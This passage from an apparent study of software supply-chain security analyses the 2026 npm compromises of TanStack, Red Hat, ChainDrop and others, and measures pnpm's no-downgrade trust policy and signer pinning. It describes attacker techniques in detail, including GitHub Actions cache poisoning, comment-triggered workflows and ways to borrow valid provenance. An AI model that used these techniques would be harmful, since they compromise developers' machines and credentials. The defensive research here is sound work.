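An attacker who knows the rule can leave the email address unchanged and avoid recovery codes. They would then need another way past the second factor, such as a token that skips it, at least until npm limits those tokens to staging. Keeping the second factor on a separate physical key makes this much harder, because an attacker who controls the computer remotely still has to get the maintainer to touch the key.

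Collina also wants npm to look for unusual behaviour, such as a release from a new device, a new time zone or a session less than an hour old. This could catch an attacker who copies a maintainer's cookies to another machine. It would be much less likely to catch one who publishes from the maintainer's own computer during the maintainer's usual hours.

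## The TanStack and Red Hat compromises of 2026: malicious releases with valid provenance

The malicious axios release stood out because it lacked the project's usual provenance. Six weeks later, on 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious releases of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, all with valid provenance. On 1 June the same thing happened to packages from the software company Red Hat. Each set of releases came from the project's own GitHub repository, through a workflow that npm trusted.

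### How outside code reached TanStack's release workflow

The attacker did not need a maintainer's password or an npm token. They began with a "pwn request", using a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that one of TanStack's workflows would run automatically. TanStack's own post-mortem, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, traces the attack through three steps:

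1. On the morning of 11 May the attacker opened a pull request. GitHub held back the project's ordinary tests until a maintainer approved them. But another workflow, which measured how much each change added to the size of the libraries, used a trigger that skips this approval. It downloaded the attacker's code and ran it inside TanStack's build system.
2. The attacker's code tampered with the cache, a store of downloaded packages that workflows reuse to save time. The release workflow used the same cache. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours.
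3. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. It loaded the cache, and the attacker's files ran on the build machine. They copied the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The size-measuring workflow ran outside code in a separate job with read-only permissions to limit the danger, but those permissions did not apply to GitHub's cache.

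The malware broke the project's tests, so the workflow never reached its own publishing step, but the malware already had the token it needed to publish. A second merge a minute later started another run, with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26, npm accepted 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package.

The malware stole cloud, GitHub and npm credentials from machines that installed the malicious releases, then used those credentials to infect other packages. By the end of the day Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral. The attack also reached the GitHub environment of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports no unauthorised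 access to customers' production systems.

Outside researchers raised the alarm at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts of its own. Its maintainers had to wait for npm's staff to withdraw most of the releases, because npm does not let a maintainer remove a package that others depend on. The broken tests helped the researchers, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

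### What npm checked

npm first checked that GitHub had signed the identity token. It had, because the token belonged to a real job on one of GitHub's machines. The attacker had copied it, not forged it.

npm then compared the repository and workflow file with the ones TanStack had registered. They matched, because the maintainers' own release workflow was running. The token identifies a job but not the program within the job that sends it, so npm could not distinguish the malware from the publishing step.

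The provenance also had a valid signature, and it accurately listed TanStack's repository, the main branch and the usual workflow. But the malware came from the cache, and npm's provenance does not list what a job loads from there. Someone who read the source code on that branch would have found nothing wrong.

Several reports, including Unit 42's, described the releases as having provenance at SLSA's Build L3. SLSA (2026) corrected this in a post about the attack, explaining that npm's provenance meets only L2 and that the isolation L3 requires would have blocked the attack. The mistake suggested that the strictest level had failed, when TanStack's build had never met it.

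### What would have stopped the TanStack attack

Restricting publishing to the main branch would not have helped, because the release workflow was running on main. Unit 42 partly blames the lack of such a rule, but it also reports that the provenance listed the main branch. Requiring a maintainer's approval before the release job started would probably not have helped either, because the maintainer had just merged a fix and would have had no reason to refuse.

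TanStack could have stopped the attack by thoroughly isolating its release job. The simplest step was to ignore the shared cache and download every package afresh, which would have kept the attacker's files out. TanStack could also have let only a separate job request identity tokens, with that job starting after the tests passed and doing nothing but uploading the result. The tests failed on 11 May, so that job would not have started. But a more careful attacker would have left the tests working and altered the finished package, which the job would then have uploaded. The cache was therefore the more important weakness. GitHub's restrictions of June 2026 now cover it, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

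Requiring approval after the build would also have had a good chance of stopping the malicious releases. With staged publishing, the maintainers would have found 84 unexpected releases in the queue, all from failed workflow runs, but npm made the feature generally available eleven days after the compromise. TanStack's post-mortem lists the lack of review for individual releases as a weakness of trusted publishing and suggests returning to short-lived tokens with manual review.

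TanStack removed the dangerous trigger, cleared its caches and tightened its publishing controls. It also considered restricting pull requests, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

### Red Hat: publishing from throwaway branches

The attack on Red Hat began when the attacker took control of an employee's GitHub account after the employee installed a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). The account could write to repositories that hold the code for the website where customers manage Red Hat's cloud services.

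Red Hat had protected the main branch, so nobody could push changes to it directly and a colleague had to review them first. BoostSecurity found that this protection held throughout the attack. The attacker instead created new branches, which needed no review, each with a workflow that published malicious packages as soon as the branch appeared. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

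Red Hat counted 32 compromised packages, and the SANS Internet Storm Center put the number of malicious versions at roughly 90 or more. The harm seems to have been limited because the packages were meant for Red Hat's own website. Red Hat says that none of its products contained the malicious versions and that customers did not need to act.

The attacker was still using the account more than nine hours after the first release. By then they had also added files to other branches. These files would start malware when a developer opened the project in VS Code or began a session with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Removing the packages from npm did not remove these files.

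npm's checks again produced accurate answers. GitHub had signed the token for a real job. The repository was the right one, because the employee's account had permission to write to it. The workflow file also had the right name, because the attacker had copied the name of the registered one. npm does not compare the contents of the file, so a workflow that was seconds old passed as the project's release workflow.

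The provenance of the Red Hat releases accurately listed the repository, the attacker's commit and the throwaway branch. For one release the branch was `oidc-61fff775`, which had existed for about a second. The branch name was good evidence that the release had skipped review, whereas TanStack's provenance contained nothing suspicious. npm did not check the branch name, and according to BoostSecurity, neither do people who only check whether a package has provenance from the expected repository.

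A GitHub environment could have closed this gap. A project can set up an environment that only jobs on protected branches may use, and enter its name in npm's trusted publisher settings. GitHub enforces the branch rule, and npm rejects any token that lacks the environment's name. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not done this, because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded. With the rule in place, the attacker would have had to get a malicious change past a reviewer or find an account that could change the rule.

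Staged publishing, by then available, would have stopped the attack too if Red Hat had required it.

BoostSecurity objects that projects have to opt in to the safe settings. It quotes the security researcher Adnan Khan, who said that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". A PAT, or personal access token, is a stored secret that gives access to a GitHub account. Khan is right about projects where anyone who can push a branch can publish a release. But a project can require reviews and protect branches to limit what a GitHub account can do alone. Those safeguards do not stop a thief who has an npm token that skips two-factor authentication.

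### A comment and a commit: two later cases

On 28 August a stranger published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code generator with about 671,000 downloads a month. *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the project's release workflow started whenever someone commented `npm publish` on a pull request, without checking who wrote it. The stranger opened two pull requests and commented on them. The workflow then installed and ran the stranger's code in a job that had permission to publish.

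Eight of the ten malicious releases were stable versions across four release lines, so they also reached projects that had stayed on older lines. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The stable versions were available for about three hours, according to Wiz (2026).

npm had verified the right repository and the right workflow file. A branch rule would not have stopped the release, because GitHub runs comment-triggered workflows from a project's default branch. A check that the commenter was a maintainer would have. npm's decision in October to reject identity tokens from such workflows now closes this route for every project.

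In September an attacker published malware known as GHAPPIER in dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI agents to outside software. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports findings from the security company CloudSEK. The attacker had access to the maintainer's GitHub account for 105 minutes and could push changes straight to the main branch. They changed three lines so every push started the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so it could publish without anyone present. The malicious version was the package's latest release for about 36 minutes.

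The malware ran when a user started the program, not during installation, so npm 12's block on install scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

### How ChainDrop published

ChainDrop, a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages on 4 August, spread by two routes. It began with the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, describes how the attacker pushed malicious commits to the main branches of three repositories. The projects' own workflows then published eleven packages with valid provenance. The attacker tried to make the change look routine, even adding a test that required the malicious install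 script to be present, but deleted the test about 20 minutes later, before the release.

The worm infected everything else by using credentials it stole from machines where people had installed an infected package. By that evening Likhith had counted 433 more packages and 2,201 malicious versions. Microsoft found that the worm looked for npm tokens that could write to packages and skip two-factor authentication. It then downloaded each package a token covered, added itself and published the result as a new version. Many of these versions had no matching commit in the project's repository.

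Researchers disagree about whether the worm could also use trusted publishing by itself. Likhith lists this among the worm's general abilities, while Microsoft describes it as a path for targeted workflows. Unit 42 found that the path could run only in one workflow, in a repository of the search software OpenSearch, and never saw it run. Unit 42's account is the most specific of the three, and Microsoft's is consistent with it.

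The worm got into about 98% of the infected packages through stolen credentials, mainly npm tokens, and into the other 2% through hijacked workflows. But that 2% included keyv and two other packages with nearly 150 million weekly downloads each. npm's planned limit on tokens would block the worm's most common route, but not the hijacked workflows that put it into these popular packages.

Backstage, a tool for building internal websites for developers, was one of the projects that ran the worm. Its lockfile did not protect it, because some of its tests create a new application and install the newest packages. Likhith found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials.

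The table compares two safeguards, staged publishing and a rule that only protected branches can publish, across the hijacked workflows.

| Case | How the attacker reached the workflow | Protected branches only | Approval of each finished release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | A stranger's pull request and a shared cache | No help, because the workflow ran on main | Would probably have stopped it |
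| Red Hat | A stolen GitHub account and new branches | Would have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen | A stranger's comment on a pull request | No help, because the workflow ran from the default branch | Would probably have stopped it |
| keyv and related packages | A stolen GitHub account and pushes to main | Only if changes to main needed someone else's review | Yes, unless the attacker could also pass npm's second factor |
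| GHAPPIER | A stolen GitHub account and pushes to main | Only if changes to main needed someone else's review | Yes, unless the attacker could also pass npm's second factor |

### How common hijacked workflows are

The technique predated 2026. Khan had documented the cache weakness in 2024, and *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes how attackers used it that year against Ultralytics, an image-recognition package on PyPI. TanStack admitted that it had not audited its use of a trigger long known to be dangerous.

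The 119 malicious versions that Santos-Grueiro traced to projects' own trusted publishers came from 46 packages, or 2.8% of the 1,654 attacked packages in the census. The true number of hijacked packages must be higher, because TanStack and Red Hat alone account for 74, and the other cases described here bring the total to 87. The census covers only packages that appear in GitHub's malware advisories and have an established release history. GHAPPIER had no advisory eleven days after the attack, when CloudSEK published its report.

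Even if the true share were several times higher, attackers would still have compromised most of the packages by other methods. But a count of packages understates the danger, because it gives keyv the same weight as a package nobody uses.

### Whether provenance failed

Collina's criticism of provenance in Adventures in Nodeland fits the TanStack releases much better than it fitted axios. Unit 42 drew a similar lesson from the TanStack attack, calling provenance checks "necessary but no longer sufficient".

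SLSA replies that the provenance was accurate but is only evidence that somebody still has to judge. SLSA has its own standard to defend, but TanStack reached much the same conclusion about the attack it suffered. According to the saltdata blog, TanStack said in its follow-up that provenance and trusted publishing had worked as advertised and that the project had designed its workflow badly.

SLSA is right about the records, since none of the provenance in these cases was false. The provenance also helped investigators. BoostSecurity could trace a malicious Red Hat release to a particular commit and branch, even though the attacker had deleted the branch and npm had removed the package, whereas nobody could establish which credential the attacker had used in the axios attack. Sigstore's public log still holds the Red Hat record and another identifying the attacker's commit in the GHAPPIER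 case. Unit 42 advises investigators to work from the log entry and the workflow's identity instead of asking whether the signature is valid.

None of this helped someone who installed a TanStack package at 19:30 on 11 May. Provenance could have protected that person only if npm or their installer had checked more of the information in it. Both runs that published the malicious TanStack releases failed seconds after the uploads. According to SLSA, an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught them within minutes, but the usual tools do not check for this. A check of the branch name would have caught the Red Hat releases. Both checks would take little effort, but an attacker who knew about them could often avoid them by leaving the tests intact or publishing from main.

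SLSA also suggests that independent groups rebuild packages from the listed source and compare the results. A rebuild would have exposed the TanStack releases, because the malware was not in the source code. In keyv's case, the attacker had committed the malware to the project's own repository, so a faithful rebuild would have included it.

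## pnpm's no-downgrade policy: refusing releases with weaker evidence

The installer pnpm can refuse a release such as axios 1.14.1 on the user's machine, even though npm accepted it. Zoltan Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, introduced this check in November 2025 as the setting `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, which Kochan's *pnpm 10.21* describes. The setting is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn it on. Santos-Grueiro also measured how often the check blocks ordinary installs and how many known attacks it would have caught.

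### How the rule works

pnpm reads the publication date and evidence of each version from the registry, then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the evidence for each version. In pnpm 10, a version from a trusted publisher ranks 2, a version with provenance alone ranks 1, and a version with neither ranks 0. (The numbers only stand for the order.)
2. It finds the highest rank among all versions published before the one it is about to install. Only dates count here, not version numbers. If the version is a stable release, pnpm leaves out prereleases, so a test version cannot raise the standard for stable ones.
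3. It refuses the version if its rank is below that maximum.

In symbols, pnpm refuses version v when

`rank(v) < max { rank(u) : u published before v }`

If a package has never had any evidence, the maximum is 0 and pnpm refuses nothing.

Kochan has since changed the ranking twice. *pnpm 11.4* stopped counting a trusted publisher without provenance, and *pnpm 11.5* put staged releases at the top because a maintainer has to approve them with a second factor.

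| Evidence for a version | Rank in pnpm 10 | Rank since pnpm 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release, approved with a second factor | Depends on its other evidence | 3 |
| Trusted publisher with provenance | 2 | 2 |
| Trusted publisher without provenance | 2 | 0 |
| Provenance alone | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the weather site from the first section had used pnpm 10 with this policy and no lockfile, then at 01:00 UTC on 31 March pnpm would have picked axios 1.14.1 as the newest version in the site's range. Version 1.14.0 had come from a trusted publisher, so the maximum rank was 2. Version 1.14.1 had no evidence and ranked 0, so pnpm would have stopped the whole install with an error. Since versions 11.28 and 12.7, pnpm instead looks for the newest version in the range that passes the check, here 1.14.0.

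pnpm would also have refused the attacker's other release, 0.30.4. Earlier 0.x releases had no evidence either, but 1.14.0 was already public, and pnpm compares across the whole package. For the same reason it refuses 0.30.3, which the real maintainers published.

pnpm 10 checks a version only when selecting it, so it would have kept installing 1.14.1 for a project whose lockfile already listed it. Newer versions of pnpm recheck the lockfile's entries at each install unless the project opts out. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* suggests opting out only where every change to the lockfile comes from a trusted author.

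The check also depends on the metadata the registry provides. Some private registries and mirrors leave out publication dates, in which case pnpm by default skips the check with a warning. If a mirror dropped the evidence from every release, pnpm would have nothing to compare, and every release would pass.

### A security fix that looks like an attack

semver is a library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let an attacker freeze a program with a specially written version string. They released the fix as 7.5.2, with provenance. Many projects still used the older 6.x line, so in July a maintainer copied the fix there and published it by hand as 6.3.1. Engineers call this a backport.

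Version 6.3.1 of semver has no provenance, so it ranks 0. Version 7.5.2 came out earlier and ranks 1, so pnpm refuses 6.3.1 and reports a "possible package takeover". The same comparison stops axios 1.14.1, and pnpm cannot distinguish the two cases by rank. No 6.x release has followed, so a package that needs the fixed version of semver 6 has no other version to use.

A pnpm user asked for the check to compare releases only within the same major version, which would let 6.3.1 through. A pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish under any major version, so only the publication date puts releases in a reliable order. About four months later, the axios attacker published under two major versions, and a comparison within each would have missed 0.30.4.

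pnpm can accept or refuse the same security fix depending on how it was published. On 29 April 2026, the maintainers of the uuid package backported one fix to three older release lines. They published 13.0.1 by hand, then 12.0.1 and 11.1.1 minutes later through their usual trusted-publisher workflow. pnpm refuses only 13.0.1. The later releases would have given a person good reason to accept it, but pnpm's rule doesn't take them into account. The project published 13.0.2 through the trusted publisher on 4 May, and pnpm accepts it.

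### How many installs the policy breaks

In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro ran pnpm 10.29.3 with the policy on 1,997 packages: the 1,000 most downloaded on npm and 997 chosen at random from the 10,000 most recently updated. Each run used no lockfile and executed no package code. It requested the package's latest version from the live registry and determined which version of every dependency to install.

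The policy blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). All but one of these 92 installs succeeded without the policy. In 83 cases the refused release belonged to a dependency, so the person running the install might never have heard of the package that caused the block.

All 92 failures came from 34 releases. semver 6.3.1 alone caused 29, including 14 of the 16 among popular packages. Because so few releases were responsible, the failure rates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.0% to 4.5% for popular packages and 4.1% to 11.7% for recently updated ones. A second random draw a week later gave 9.2%. The recently updated packages also come from two days of publishing, so their failure rate may not hold for npm as a whole.

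The popular packages that failed were all tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript, such as plugins for the Babel compiler. The 1.6% figure may understate how often installs would fail for users of popular packages, because many of them don't install the latest version. When Santos-Grueiro requested each package's most downloaded version instead, 27 installs failed, compared with 15 for the latest versions on the same day.

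One lapse in provenance can cause trouble for a long time. In July 2024, undici-types, a package that many TypeScript projects install indirectly, published a release without the provenance that earlier releases had. The next several releases also lacked it, and pnpm refuses all of them. Two major lines of @types/node, which describes Node.js to the TypeScript compiler, accept only undici-types 6.21.x, and pnpm refuses the only release in that range.

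Users deal with these blocks by making exceptions. More than a third of the repositories that turn on the policy exempt at least one release, and 994 exempt semver 6.3.1. An exception for an exact version is fairly safe if someone has reviewed that version, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages. Someone who exempted all of axios after pnpm refused the maintainers' 0.30.3 would have let in the attacker's 0.30.4.

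aube, another package manager with the same rule, has exceptions built in. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists 12 packages that it exempts by default, under the heading "Wall of shame". semver and undici-types are on it, and so are ua-parser-js and eslint-config-prettier, whose maintainers' stolen credentials attackers have already used to publish malware. The exceptions are understandable, since these packages publish with inconsistent evidence, but aube's users get no warning from this check if someone attacks one of them again.

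When a release is blocked, aube recommends comparing its publisher, source tag and commit with those of the last trusted release, inspecting the package's contents, and checking the project's repository and security advisories for a compromised account, a workflow outage or an intentional manual release. This is sound advice for one release, but it is a lot of work for a programmer who is trying to install a test tool and is blocked by a three-year-old version of semver.

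### How many attacks it catches

The study tests the benefits in two ways. The first uses the 12 documented incidents introduced earlier, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. Registries have removed those releases, so Santos-Grueiro rebuilt their records from advisories and post-mortems, placed them in each package's release history and applied the rule.

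It refuses 17 of the 41. In five incidents it catches every malicious release, and in the other seven it catches none.

| Incident | Strongest earlier evidence | Malicious releases refused |
|---|---|---|
| ultralytics on PyPI (2024) | Signed attestations | 2 of 2 |
| @rspack/core (2024) | Provenance | 1 of 1 |
| eslint-config-prettier (2025) | Provenance | 4 of 4 |
| nx (2025) | Provenance | 8 of 8 |
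| axios (2026) | Trusted publisher | 2 of 2 |
| Seven other incidents | None | 0 of 24 |

pnpm does not install PyPI packages, so the ultralytics result comes from applying an equivalent rule to PyPI's records. It covers only the two releases that the attacker uploaded with a token, and not the earlier ones that came through the project's hijacked workflow.

The split arises because the rule can detect missing evidence only if the package had some before. Thirteen of the 24 releases it misses date from before npm offered provenance, so the rule would probably do better against the same attacks today. However, the records for @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier are less certain, because Santos-Grueiro inferred from other facts about the attacks that the malicious releases lacked provenance.

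Comparing each release with all earlier ones makes a large difference, because a rule that checked only the previous release would have caught only five of the 41. Once a malicious release without evidence is public, the next one's evidence is no weaker than its predecessor's. In the nx attack, such a rule would have caught only the first of eight.

Twelve incidents are too few to show how often attacked packages had evidence on earlier releases, so the study also uses its census of npm malware advisories. A package counts only if it had at least three clean versions that were at least a month old at the time of the attack, which excludes packages that attackers created. Of the 1,654 packages in the census, 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on a release before the attack.

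The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because the 1,654 packages come from only 33 separate incidents. Worms and similar campaigns hit many packages at once, often from the same project and with the same publishing habits. Two campaigns account for about half of the packages with earlier evidence, and without them the share is 9.3%. In one of the five largest campaigns nearly every package had earlier evidence, and in another almost none did.

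The rule would refuse at most 507 (12%) of the 4,229 malicious versions in these packages. This is an upper bound because Santos-Grueiro had to assume that the removed versions lacked evidence. The 119 versions published through projects' own trusted publishers did have evidence, and all of them pass. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases in the documented incidents, more than twice as many as the rule.

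The policy will probably catch more compromised releases as trusted publishing spreads, since more packages will have earlier releases with strong evidence to compare against. It will also block more fixes that maintainers publish by hand.

### How attackers could pass the check

The attackers in these results were not trying to get past the rule. With the access they had, they could have got 15 of the 17 refused releases past it, because pnpm checks only whether a release has evidence, not which repository the evidence names.

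The nx attacker had a stolen publishing token, and earlier nx releases had provenance. The attacker could have created a public GitHub repository, written a workflow there to publish nx with the token, and turned on npm's provenance option. The malicious release would have had provenance naming the attacker's repository. It would have ranked 1, the same as the real releases, so pnpm would have accepted it. This method would have worked for 13 of the 17 releases, those of nx, @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier.

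The axios attacker needed a trusted publisher to match the evidence for 1.14.0. They controlled the maintainer's npm account, so they could have replaced the project's trusted publisher with their own workflow. Besides the two axios releases, the remaining two are the ultralytics uploads.

None of this is difficult for an attacker who already has the credentials. Attackers have had little reason to do it, since npm accepts releases without evidence and few installers compare a release's evidence with that of earlier ones. If many more people turned on the policy, attackers would presumably soon have a reason.

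The new top rank for staged releases is harder to fake because someone has to pass a second-factor check, which a thief with only a token could not do. But once a project stages one release, it must stage every later one too. When Santos-Grueiro compared pnpm 10 with pnpm 12, seven recently updated packages that installed under version 10 failed under version 12, five of them because a project had staged one release but not a later one. Kochan says that the new rank prevents false alarms when a project moves from staged releases to weaker evidence, but if these five releases were legitimate, blocking them was that kind of false alarm. The change does fix the reverse problem, in which pnpm blocked the staged releases themselves.

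### Pinning the signer's identity

An installer could catch borrowed provenance by remembering who signed earlier releases and raising an alert when the signer changes. This is called pinning. The signer here is a build workflow, which the signing certificate names. For the tide-tables project from the section on trusted publishing, the certificate for version 2.1.0 might contain

`harbour/tide-tables/.github/workflows/publish.yml@refs/tags/v2.1.0`

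The part after the @ sign is the branch or tag that the workflow ran from. If the project publishes from a new tag each time, the next certificate will end in `v2.2.0`, and a pin on the full text will report a new signer even though nothing important has changed.

Santos-Grueiro examined 165 npm and PyPI packages with at least two releases signed this way. Pinning the full identity raises an alert for 125 of them (75.8%). Leaving out the branch or tag reduces the share to 13.9%. The deployed tools are closer to the lower figure, because GitHub's verification command ignores the branch and tag by default.

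| What the pin compares | Packages with at least one alert |
|---|---|
| Repository, workflow file, and branch or tag | 75.8% |
| The same, but accepting any tag | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow file | 13.9% |
| Repository only | 7.9% |

A pin that leaves out the branch would not have detected the Red Hat attack, because the throwaway branch was the only part of the identity that looked wrong. A pin that accepted any tag but checked branches against those used before would have raised an alert, assuming that Red Hat's earlier releases came from its ordinary branches. Some projects use a separate branch for each older release line and would need to list those branches. Santos-Grueiro recommends pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and keeping branch names in the pin for projects that publish from such branches. Accepting any tag would help PyPI projects most, because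 about three quarters of the PyPI packages in the samples sign only from tags, compared with 18% on npm.

Even pinning only the repository would catch the evasions described above, since the repository in the attacker's provenance would be different. It would also raise an alert when a project changes repositories, as eslint-scope did when its code moved into one shared with other ESLint packages.

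Used alone, though, a signer pin would have caught none of the 41 malicious releases, because they had no workflow signature and a pin can compare two signers only when both exist. The no-downgrade rule detects missing evidence and a pin detects changed evidence, so using both catches releases that either would miss alone. Neither would have caught the TanStack attack, where the attacker published from the real repository, workflow and branch.

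Pinning the account that published a release does little against stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro identified the publishing account for 21 of the malicious npm releases, partly by inference, and in every case that account had published the package before. Pinning the account's email address as well would have caught both axios releases, but it would also have raised 17 more alerts across the four samples. An attacker who knew about that check could evade it by leaving the address unchanged.

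### Letting the project declare its own policy

Both the no-downgrade rule and pins rely on guesses, based on past releases, about how a project's maintainers mean to publish. If the maintainers could declare their publishing arrangements to the registry, it could refuse any upload that didn't match them. This would protect every user, not only those who had turned on a setting in pnpm.

Santos-Grueiro tested two possible declarations, inferring from each package's history what its maintainers might have declared. Under the stricter one, a project names its repository and the registry accepts only releases with evidence from that repository. The looser one also lets a project mark an older release line as published by hand, and the registry accepts releases on that line without evidence.

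The table compares them with pnpm's rule and with the change that the pnpm user asked for, which is to compare releases separately within each release line. For each alternative, it shows how many of the 92 failed installs would still fail, and how many of the 17 malicious releases that pnpm's rule refuses would still be refused.

| Rule | Installs that still fail, of 92 | Malicious releases refused, of 17 |
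|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule | 92 | 17 |
| Separate comparison within each line | At least 33 | 14 |
| Declared repository only | At least 86 to 91 | 17 |
| Declared repository, with some lines published by hand | At least 39 to 45 | 14 or 15 |

The ranges arise because a declaration would have changed later events, as in the axios 0.30 line. If Santos-Grueiro uses the line's actual history, it counts as published by hand, and the registry accepts both the maintainers' 0.30.3 and the attacker's 0.30.4. If the registry had enforced the policy from the start, the line could never have come to count as published by hand, and the registry would have refused both releases.

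No version of the rule accepts the backports and also blocks the attacks on the same release lines. A declaration does not remove that trade-off, but it leaves the decision to the maintainers, who can fix the problem by publishing backports through the usual workflow. uuid's maintainers took five days to do so. The strict declaration would also reject borrowed provenance, because it checks which repository the evidence names.

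Another way to reduce failures is to stop checking old releases. pnpm has had a setting for this since version 10.27, described in Kochan's *pnpm 10.27*. Every release behind the popular failures was more than 600 days old, so ignoring releases over a year old would have let all the popular packages install. This seems the best immediate remedy for semver 6.3.1, which has been public since 2023. It would not help with new backports, and an old release is not safe merely because nobody has reported it. In 157 repositories, the policy does almost nothing because users chose an age limit so short that pnpm stops checking a release before it is old enough for the project to install.

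npm and crates.io already offer parts of a declared policy by letting maintainers block uploads made with tokens. In the documented incidents, this setting would have stopped all 20 malicious releases that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 that they published from a maintainer's account. That is slightly better than pnpm's rule, and the setting does not depend on earlier evidence or on users turning anything on. The thief also cannot get around it by adding provenance, because the registry rejects the token itself.

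Projects that have moved to trusted publishing seem to lose little by refusing tokens. In the study's crates.io samples, 18 of the 26 packages with a trusted publisher had turned on the setting that refuses tokens. After adopting trusted publishing, the 26 packages together used a token for only three of 519 releases.

An attacker who takes over an account can change any declaration the account is allowed to change. Santos-Grueiro suggests that registries delay such changes and record them in a public log, so that users have time to reject releases made under a new policy. Declarations can also cause problems for the people who make them. Browsers once let a website declare which cryptographic keys they should accept for it, and a site that later changed its keys could lock out its visitors. Few sites used the feature, many of those that did made mistakes, and Chrome removed it.

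An easier improvement would be for registries to publish how each uploader proved their identity. They can tell whether an upload came from a token, a logged-in session or a trusted publisher, but their public records do not distinguish a token from a session. With that information, an installer could treat a maintainer's hand-published backport differently from a release made with a token. It would also have shown which kind of credential the axios attacker used.

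## Verified badges on editor extensions: the Visual Studio Code Marketplace

VS Code users get extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace. Its best-known sign of trust is a blue check mark beside the publisher's name and domain. The mark applies to the publisher, unlike the evidence that pnpm compares, which applies to a single release.

According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, extensions have the same permissions as VS Code itself, so a malicious one can read and change files, send data over the network and start other programs.

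### How a publisher earns the badge

Suppose the maintainer of tide-tables also publishes a VS Code extension and owns the domain harbour.example. Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions* describes how she would apply for the badge:

1. She enters the domain in her publisher settings. It has to be a whole domain with a working, encrypted website, so a subdomain such as harbour.github.io does not qualify.
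2. The Marketplace gives her a line of text to add to the domain's DNS settings, which tell other computers where to find the site. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The Marketplace confirms that the text is there, and its staff review her request within five business days.

In June 2024 Microsoft made the review stricter. *Merge pull request #7395 from mariaghiondea/patch-1* (Trogh, 2024) updated the guide to say that staff also consider the website, the content of the extensions and the publisher's reputation, and that new publishers need a good record of at least six months. A publisher who later changes their display name loses the badge.

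Domains are cheap, and owning one reveals little about the owner's intentions. The six-month rule makes a malicious newcomer wait for the badge, but some attackers will wait longer. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) mentions one who bought more than 30 plugins for WordPress, the website software, planted a backdoor and left it inactive for eight months. Someone who bought a verified VS Code publisher and kept its display name might well keep the badge too.

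### What Microsoft checks at each release

The Marketplace checks every release, whether or not the publisher has a badge. Several antivirus engines scan each new extension and each update before it goes live. The Marketplace also runs the extension in an isolated virtual machine to see how it behaves, and searches it for passwords and keys the author may have left in by mistake.

Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) adds that the company scans each release again shortly after publication and rescans the whole Marketplace from time to time. By June 2025, it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. When Microsoft removes an extension for malware, VS Code also uninstalls it from users' machines.

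The Marketplace signs each release, and VS Code checks the signature during installation. A valid signature shows that the file came from the Marketplace and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature is Microsoft's, so a malicious update that passes the scans is signed too. In June 2025, Microsoft listed signing by publishers only as possible future work.

The table compares the badge with npm's provenance.

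| | Verified badge | npm provenance |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A publisher | One release |
| What it links to | A domain | A repository, commit and build workflow |
| When the registry checks it | When the publisher applies | At each upload that includes it |
| What happens if a thief publishes with a stolen token | The release appears under the usual badge | The release lacks the usual record, unless the thief creates another |

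The badge stays the same from one release to the next, so it cannot give a warning about a particular release, as the missing provenance did in the axios attack.

### The Nx Console compromise

Nx Console is a VS Code extension made by Nx, whose build tool an attacker had compromised in August 2025 with a stolen npm token. The extension had more than 2.2 million installs when an attacker published a malicious version, 18.95.0, on 18 May 2026 (Kurmi, *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, 2026). Nx's own report, Hsu's *Postmortem: Nx Console v18.95.0 supply-chain compromise* (2026), traces the attack to the TanStack compromise a week earlier.

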